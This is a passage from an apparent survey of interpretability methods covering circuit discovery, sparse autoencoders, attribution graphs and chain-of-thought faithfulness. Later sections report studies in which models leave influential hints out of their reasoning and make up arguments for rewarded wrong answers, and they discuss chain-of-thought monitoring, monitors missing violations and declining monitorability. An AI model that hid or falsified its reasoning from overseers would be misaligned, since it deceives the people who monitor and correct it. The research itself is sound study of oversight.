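Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It did less well on other tasks, and the results depended strongly on the choice of corrupted prompts. ACDC can also miss redundancy. If either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, it deletes the one it tests first, so the resulting circuit is faithful but not complete.

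ACDC needs a separate run for each edge it tests. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. If an edge carries e in the clean run and e′ in the corrupted run, the change in the output measure L is approximately

L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

This estimate assumes that L changes linearly between the two values. If L were e², with e = 1 and e′ = 0, the true change would be −1, but the gradient at e = 1 is 2, so the estimate is −2. The method also fails wherever the output has levelled off, as does gradient-based attribution to input tokens.

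Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, checked these estimates on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates were typically about twice as large as the true effects and correlated weakly with them (R² = 0.27). Attribution patching still recovered human-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, because inaccurate estimates can identify a circuit as long as the important edges rank near the top. However, human-made circuits are themselves imperfect, so agreement with them is limited evidence that a method is accurate.

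Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a first filter, then running ACDC on the remaining edges. Other researchers have tried to improve attribution patching's estimates. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Hanna and colleagues made the discovered circuits more faithful by using integrated gradients. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

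### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87 per cent figure for the name circuit comes from one particular way of removing the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven influential studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the name circuit with several variations of the procedure.

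Cutting individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with values from a single other prompt instead of an average lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. Cutting edges at the specific positions that Wang and colleagues had named best matches the claimed circuit. This gave a median score well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

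The score also depends on whether one averages before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100 per cent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread in the real circuit too, with a few prompts reaching tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

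Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, not that circuits are meaningless. One of their examples is a tiny Transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information and makes the edge seem essential, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing and makes it seem irrelevant. Conmy and colleagues had counted such edges as part of the true circuit, but they searched for the circuit by replacing values. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

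Researchers can set attention heads in GPT-2 Small to zero to study how the model comes to output a name at all, or replace them with averages to study how it selects between the names. Differences between the two scores are not a problem as long as researchers state which question they are studying. However, this does not explain why scores vary between prompts, since the ablation and the task are the same for all of them.

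### From templates to other prompts

With templates, researchers don't have to match token positions across prompts, but a circuit found on one pattern may not work on another. Even within the study's templates, Miller and colleagues found higher scores when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. In the prompts that repeated both names, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a behaviour that Wang and colleagues' account does not cover.

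Activation patching can also miss important components when a search corrupts only one part of a template. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", the method detected most of the S-inhibition heads but at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, most variants of the method found all three name movers, but none found the S-inhibition heads.

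There is better evidence that individual heads keep their roles on other inputs. On sequences of random tokens, which share nothing with the templates, the two previous-token heads still attended to the preceding token more than any other heads did, and two of the induction heads matched repeated patterns and copied what came next. In the name circuit, though, induction heads use this ability to pass on a position instead of predicting the next word. What a head does on one task is therefore only a partial guide to what it contributes to another.

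Work on more varied inputs is at an early stage. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note that many mechanistic studies still concern the prediction of a single token, while people use language models to write whole replies. They credit Haklay and colleagues (2025) with a way to discover circuits for inputs of different lengths. This removes one reason for using rigid templates, but researchers still have to test each circuit on prompts that were not used to find it.

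## Sparse features and attribution graphs

The circuit for choosing a name consists of whole attention heads and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, which are hard to interpret one by one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to many unrelated concepts. If a neuron is active on text about bridges, on French verbs and on dates, its activation does not show which of them is present.

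The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of a neuron of its own. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with each other. Two neurons, for example, could hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

d(1) = (1, 0), d(2) = (−0.5, 0.87), d(3) = (−0.5, −0.87)

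The first neuron is used by all three features, so it is polysemantic. To read the features, take the dot product of the activation vector with each direction and set negative results to zero. If only feature 1 is active, the vector is (1, 0) and the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features appear at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out to (0, 0) and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time.

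### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody knows the directions in a real model in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn them from a large collection of saved activation vectors, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns a vector x into a list of feature activations a, and its decoder uses these to rebuild the vector:

a = ReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

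ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary usually has 16 to 128 times as many features as x has dimensions. Training minimises

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ a(j), summed over all features j

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most activations at zero, and the researcher sets its weight λ. Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions above and must reconstruct the vector (0.9, 0.1).

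| Description | Reconstruction error | Sum of activations | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 of feature 1 | 0.010 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 0.958 of feature 1 and 0.115 of feature 2 | 0 | 1.073 | 0.107 | 0.011 |

The rough description with one feature has the lower loss under the stronger penalty, but the exact description with two features has the lower loss under the weaker one. The number of features a vector seems to contain therefore depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the language model. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how active features are. For example, at λ = 0.1, lowering the single activation from 0.9 to 0.85 reduces the loss to 0.0975. Some newer versions, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest activations.

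*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) credits two studies from 2023 with showing that the method works on small Transformers, where it found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Its largest dictionary had 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 in the same year, but even this missed much of what the model used. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

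### Building an attribution graph

An SAE finds features at one place in a model but doesn't show how features in one layer produce those in the next. A transcoder is better suited to this because it imitates a computation rather than a vector. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output from a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder. In this version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

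ŷ(l) = Σ a(k) W(k→l), summed over all layers k ≤ l

Substituting these predictions for the real MLP outputs gives what the researchers call a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, they trained a transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, as it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Still, small errors in each layer add up. The reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent in this model, with an average of 88 features active per token. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, it was 21.7 per cent with 235 active features, even though the dictionary had 30 million features.

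To study a particular prompt, the researchers add an error term to each predicted MLP output, equal to the real output minus the prediction. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. These changes guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

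Fixing these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If feature s has activation a(s) and the connection from s to t has weight w(s→t), then

effect of s on t = a(s) · w(s→t)

These effects add up to the input of t. They form the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" becomes active when its input exceeds 4. It receives 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a feature for naming capitals and 1 from an error term, so its input is 6 and it is active. Without the "Texas" feature, its input would be 3 and it would be inactive. The error term supplies a sixth of the input, and the graph doesn't show where that part comes from.

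In one published graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back through features to the prompt's tokens, and the rest came from error terms. With separate transcoders for each layer, the figure for the same prompt was 37 per cent. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. They then group related features by hand.

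### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence or worked out the state first.

The attribution graph contains two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the first, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and the features promoting capitals then feed into features that promote "Austin". The second route connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin".

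The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested these steps in the original model, using features they had already grouped and labelled. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the ones for naming capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacement features that did not represent American states sometimes had to be stronger to change the answer.

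These experiments are good evidence that the state is an intermediate step in this answer. But this is a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and say that even the successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many of the failures involve attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why attention heads attended to it. They presumably did so because the word before it was also "Aunt". The induction heads in the name circuit do this kind of matching, so on such prompts analyzing whole heads explains more than a graph of millions of features.

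Error terms can also hide the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, written in jumbled capital letters, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes at the jumbled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although these can matter. For example, familiar names switch off Haiku's features for being unable to answer. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires knowing why those features were inactive.

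Finally, the replacement model may produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer show a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, while a cross-layer transcoder puts them all in the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up its answer step by step, the graph has the wrong structure. To measure such differences more generally, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of cause and effect than for long ones.

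### Are the features the model's own units?

Many sparse features have clear labels, and changing them can alter the output in the way the labels suggest. Concluding from this that the features are the units in which the model computes requires assuming that clear labels reflect something the model learned, and that the dictionary contains the right directions rather than one of many sets that fit the activations equally well.

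Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the first assumption by training SAEs on models that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. To score a feature, they had one language model describe it from examples of text that activated it. A language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples had activated the feature.

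In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially for the largest models. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random embedding for each occurrence of a token, and the scores were close to chance. This suggests that random models score well because they still receive the same vector each time a word occurs, and random layers preserve much of that regularity. A feature that is active only on the word "serendipitous" is easy to label in any such model, but it reflects the text rather than anything the model learned.

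The features of trained and random models differed in how many distinct tokens activated them. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature active on one token and 3 bits for one equally active on eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as it should if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in random models. They conclude that average label scores are inadequate evidence of learned computation, but do not claim that SAEs fail to find any. They also cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

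A label that scores well can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked the labels of Haiku's addition features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, a complete check that few other subjects allow. Based on the texts that activated one feature, they had thought it represented sums ending in 5, but it was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

### Whether the dictionary has the right directions

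Korznikov and colleagues tested the second assumption on artificial data, for which they knew the true features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each vector from about 20 of them. The SAEs also had 3,200 features, with the correct average number active.

When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions, and one came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common features, although all four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. The artificial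 features were independent of each other, unlike those in real models, so these percentages do not apply directly to real models.

The researchers compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones on real activations, mainly from the open model Gemma-2-2B. One restricted version kept the features' directions at their random starting values. Another kept the encoder at its random starting values, so chance largely determined which texts activated a feature. A milder version let each direction change as long as its cosine similarity with its random start was at least 0.8.

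The mildly restricted SAEs came close to ordinary ones on every measure. They explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary SAEs, and scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts, where ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. In that test, researchers transfer feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from the usual measures whether an SAE has learned meaningful features.

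This is a fair criticism of the measures, but the mild restriction leaves a lot of room for learning. Gemma's vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular feature. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of nearly 0.6 to that feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The fully random versions did clearly worse, accounting for only 58 to 60 per cent of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on the editing test. But they still did better than one might expect, so successful edits are not enough to establish that a dictionary has divided the model's information into the right units. The Dallas experiments are stronger in one respect, because the researchers had labelled the features in advance, whereas the editing test selects features by training for each kind of edit.

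A dictionary's features also change with its size. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. If features were the model's basic units, a larger dictionary should add missing ones without splitting those already found. A related problem is absorption, where specific features take over parts of a general one. This can leave, for example, a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

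Ameisen and colleagues respond that useful concepts exist at several levels of generality, so a dictionary should have levels too. "Matryoshka" SAEs are designed to have such levels. On artificial data from Korznikov and colleagues, these SAEs recovered a few more medium-frequency features but missed some of the most common ones. The argument for levels is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the features the model itself uses form a single flat list.

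### Probing with sparse features

A dictionary could be useful even if it is only one possible description. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes, which use the whole activation vector, did better on new types of request than probes that used only a few SAE features. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe with few meaningful inputs has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. It had earlier named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals, but it now gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

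Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse features in conditions where they might have an advantage, such as when training data is scarce or wrongly labelled. In every condition, simple logistic regression on the activations did better than SAE probes on average across the datasets. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed good at exposing accidental patterns and poor data, but the researchers then found that simpler methods could do the same. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

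These results are stronger evidence against the usefulness of SAEs than against the reality of their features. A category such as harmful intent may not match any unit of the model, and a probe on features cannot use information that the SAE failed to reconstruct. An ordinary probe also learns from labelled examples of the property it has to detect. SAEs learn without labels, so they should be most useful when nobody knows what to look for. Studies have used sparse features to help remove a bias from a classifier and to reveal unwanted preferences in a model trained to judge answers, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that each study examined a single example and some used weak alternatives for comparison. The AxBench benchmark tests a separate use of sparse features, steering a model.

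### Standing in 2026

Sparse features remain a standard tool despite these results. But in April 2026, Zhang and colleagues listed absorption, reconstruction error and the cost of training among the method's challenges. Anthropic released its tools for making attribution graphs in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), and anyone can use them on open models for which trained transcoders exist. Users can also test a graph by changing a feature and recording the effect on the model's output.

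Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest that any new type of SAE should have to beat their restricted versions by a clear margin. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations of all kinds still rarely affect what practitioners do. They mainly criticise methods that promise practical help, and exempt research whose primary aim is to understand how models work. They also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 31 per cent concerned explanations in terms of concepts, a category that includes SAEs.

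## Explanations the model gives of itself

Building an attribution graph requires a trained dictionary and access to the model's weights, but anyone can ask a model why it answered "Austin". Researchers often treat a model's own text as an explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues (2025) estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also regarded it as a way to make models interpretable. They dispute that assumption.

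A model can write a justification after its answer or a chain of thought before it. It can also report an internal state, for example that it had Texas in mind. These texts have different causal relations to the answer, so they need different standards of faithfulness.

| Text | Relation to the answer | Faithful if |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Comes too late to cause it | It names the factors that produced the answer |
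| Chain of thought | Can be one of its causes | The answer depends on what the steps say, and they omit no major influence |
| Report on an internal state | May have nothing to do with it | The model is in that state, and the report depends on it |

### Predicting answers to other questions

A good justification should help a reader predict how the model will answer related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered that pork belly is not.

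The researchers had language models write ten related questions for each explanation. Human judges then decided which answer the explanation implied, if any. Two measures summarise the result:

precision = correct predictions / questions to which the explanation implies an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between two such questions

If an explanation implies answers to eight of ten questions and the model gives six of those answers, precision is 75 per cent. An explanation about all meat applies to more varied questions than one about pork, so it is more general but not necessarily more precise.

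On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision ranged from 76.8 to 83.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Chains of thought did not score clearly better than justifications, although only a chain of thought can influence the answer. The test can detect bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision was 38.2 per cent, against 83.4 per cent for normal justifications on the same questions.

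People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility were almost unrelated to its precision (a correlation of 0.01). Noise in the ratings does not account for this, because different people's ratings correlated at 0.39. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

Precision is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because a reader who knows the true answer may predict the model's answer without any help from the explanation. Chen and colleagues collected predictions only from people who had seen the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) collects predictions both before and after people see the explanation, which isolates what it adds. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 frontier models and concluded that self-explanations help to predict behaviour (cited in Davies and Bearman, *Transparency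 Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026).

A faithful explanation can also score badly. Suppose a model gives the explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks, but wrongly classes pigs as herbivores. Readers will expect it to answer that pigs can use chopsticks, and it will answer that they cannot, even though it is following its own explanation.

### Hints that the model leaves out

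Another way to test a chain of thought is to plant an influence in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using worked examples that favoured a particular answer. For instance, the right answer in every example could be (A). *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's answers followed the bias, while its chains of thought gave other reasons without mentioning it.

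Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often made up arguments for these answers instead of mentioning the hints.

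These omissions are good evidence that a chain of thought can be incomplete, because the researchers knew that the hint had changed the answer. They do not show that the written steps were irrelevant. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes Turpin and colleagues' result as rejecting the simple picture that a question affects the answer only through the written text. The text could still be one of several ways the question affects the answer.

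### Altering the written reasoning

Lanham and colleagues changed a model's chain of thought to test whether it affected the answer. They used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. For each question in eight multiple-choice tests, they sampled 100 chains of thought, most of them three to six sentences long. In one experiment they cut the text off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

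In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those people own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. When 24 was changed to 20 in its reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent and picked 4.67 per cent from the options.

The table shows five of the tests. The two middle columns give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

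| Test | Changed by cutting (%) | Changed by a mistake (%) | Accuracy without and with chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 44 | 52 | 28, 43 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 26 | 31 | 42, 43 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 12 | 21 | 68, 71 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 12 | 23 | 71, 66 |
| Easy science (ARC) | 2 | 7 | 96, 96 |

On easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer however its written reasoning was changed, so the text explains little about how it reached that answer. On algebra problems, it relied heavily on the text. Logic questions ranked second for reliance even though writing out the reasoning barely improved accuracy on them, so a model can rely on its reasoning without benefiting much from it.

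Two further experiments tested whether the text helps for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Replacing the text with rows of dots gave the model extra computation but did not improve accuracy. When another model reworded the text, accuracy stayed almost the same, which suggests that the original wording did not contain a hidden code. Both results come from a 2023 model without the additional training that reasoning models receive.

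If editing a model's written reasoning changes its answer, the answer depends on that text, but the model may not have worked through the steps in it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that inserting a wrong value at the end of the reasoning generally disturbed answers more than cutting the end off, and that models often copied the wrong value.

### From dependence to completeness

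Even if an answer depends entirely on the written steps, they may not state all its causes. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours answer (A). The model writes three steps that argue for (A) and then chooses it, but would have chosen (B) without them. The causal route is

professor's opinion → written steps → answer

The reasoning passes Lanham and colleagues' test because cutting it changes the answer, but it fails the hint test because it never mentions the professor. Someone who read only the reasoning would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer if the professor had favoured (B).

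Such cases seem to be common. Exame reports that Zaman and Srivastava (2026) found that hints can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The failures still matter, since each test detects a different fault. Lanham and colleagues say their own tests can rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness but cannot establish that a chain of thought is faithful. That would require an independent account of the model's internal reasoning to compare it with.

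### Tasks that need written steps

One reply to these results is that a model has to write down part of its reasoning when a task is hard enough. In an ordinary Transformer, information from the upper layers can return to the lowest layers only through a token the model writes. Suppose a model has 40 layers and each step of a calculation takes ten. It can do four steps before writing anything, and a fifth has to start from what it has written. Lanham and colleagues' results on addition fit this argument, since a model of a given size relied more on its written steps for harder sums than for easier ones.

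METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested the argument with hints of varying difficulty. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the hint. Some hints stated the answer, while others required the model to do a calculation or solve a puzzle to find it. METR also measured how often each model could decipher a hint without writing out any reasoning.

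METR examined 21,272 runs in which the hint was too hard for the model to decipher without written steps. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the hint. A separate model that read the reasoning but not the prompt detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a hint and correctly identified 96.2 per cent of those that did not. It did about as well when the hint needed no written steps.

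METR's criterion is less strict than Anthropic's. If the hint is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adding 7 to get 23. This passes because the calculation is visible, although the stated reason for doing it is false. When METR required models to mention the hint, the models did not do so reliably, even for complex hints. The results may also be somewhat favourable, because the unusual prompt METR used to make the models rely on the hints could have led them to mention hints more often.

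The reply is therefore convincing for long calculations, but not for every influence on an answer. A model may need no written steps to decide to trust a professor, even if it needs many for the argument that follows. As models improve, they also need written steps for fewer tasks.

### Reports about internal states

The Dallas experiments showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas before it outputs "Austin". If the model's explanation then included Texas as an intermediate step, the explanation would be true. But the model could generate the same explanation without access to its earlier state, because people usually explain such answers that way.

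To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could replace the "Texas" features with "California" features and see whether the model's report changes. But this replacement also changes the answer to "Sacramento", from which the model could infer California. Researchers would therefore have to get the report before the answer appears, or change an internal state that doesn't affect the answer.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used this kind of intervention on ordinary reasoning. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code, and trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether its reasoning identified a flaw. A classifier that read only the text did about as well, so the probe alone revealed little about the model's computation.

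They then fixed the activations along the probe's direction at their average value. Of the 27 texts that had identified a flaw, 13 no longer did. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the written statement depends on an internal state. But the statement was about code, not the model, so the experiment is more useful as a method for testing self-reports than as evidence that they are accurate.

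### How informative reasoning text remains

AI companies also check models' written reasoning for signs of harmful behaviour. Monitorability is how well an observer, often another model, can identify what a model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that it could be fragile.

Reports from 2026 support the warning. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this lack of control as reassuring. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and had more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI based these findings largely on adversarial tests and saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. The system card for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2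 Astra, reports a further decline in monitorability on some tests, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Davies and Bearman compared OpenAI's disclosures with those of two other companies. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, though it still considers the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its written reasoning than an earlier Mythos model. The companies use different tests, so their results are hard to compare, and none publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

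OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the decline to ordinary ways of improving models. Models that predict text better can reason more without written steps, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable, although it calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

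The argument about written steps assumes a fixed number of layers, but a looped Transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can do more steps in a row. According to media reports, Astra uses this design, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not clearly confirmed it. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

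Monitoring also depends on who reads the text. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a monitoring model missed 19 per cent of Astra's violations when shown only a record of Astra's actions, and 51 per cent when also shown the full reasoning, Exame reports. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Other studies have found that reading the reasoning helps. Li and colleagues, however, gave three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct solution, and the three models' joint verdict on the 14-billion-parameter model's work matched the human label in 42 per cent of cases. Always choosing "correct" would have scored 53 per cent.

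Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. However, reasoning can predict the output well and still omit a hint that influenced both, so the reward does not directly require the model to disclose every cause.

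## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Nobody knows the true explanation of a large language model's output, so researchers can't compare a proposed explanation with it. Instead, they work out what else would be true if the explanation were faithful, and check that. For example, if the word "wonderful" made a classifier call a review positive, deleting the word should lower the probability of "positive". Failing such a check is good evidence against an explanation, but passing is weaker evidence for it, because an unfaithful explanation might pass too.

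### Deleting the chosen words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two measures. An explanation selects a set of words r from a text x. If P is the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text, then

comprehensiveness = P(x) − P(x without r)

sufficiency = P(x) − P(r alone)

Suppose the model's probability for its prediction is 0.90 on the full text, 0.35 without the chosen words and 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the chosen words are removed, here 0.55, and sufficiency is the drop when only they remain, here 0.10. A faithful explanation should therefore have high comprehensiveness but, despite the name, low sufficiency.

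A word can score well on one measure and badly on the other. In the invented review "not bad", the word "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.70 but a poor sufficiency of 0.50, because "not" alone looks negative. If a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "superb", and either word is enough for the prediction, both measures are close to zero for "superb", because the prediction barely changes whether that word is removed or is the only one kept.

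Many methods score every token instead of selecting a few. For these methods, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and average the results.

Luo and Specia list deletion under plausibility, along with indirect evidence such as successful edits at the place an explanation points to, but neither measures what people find convincing. To measure that, DeYoung and colleagues compared the selected words with those that people had marked as evidence. The table shows their results for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews; scores for agreement with people can be at most 1.

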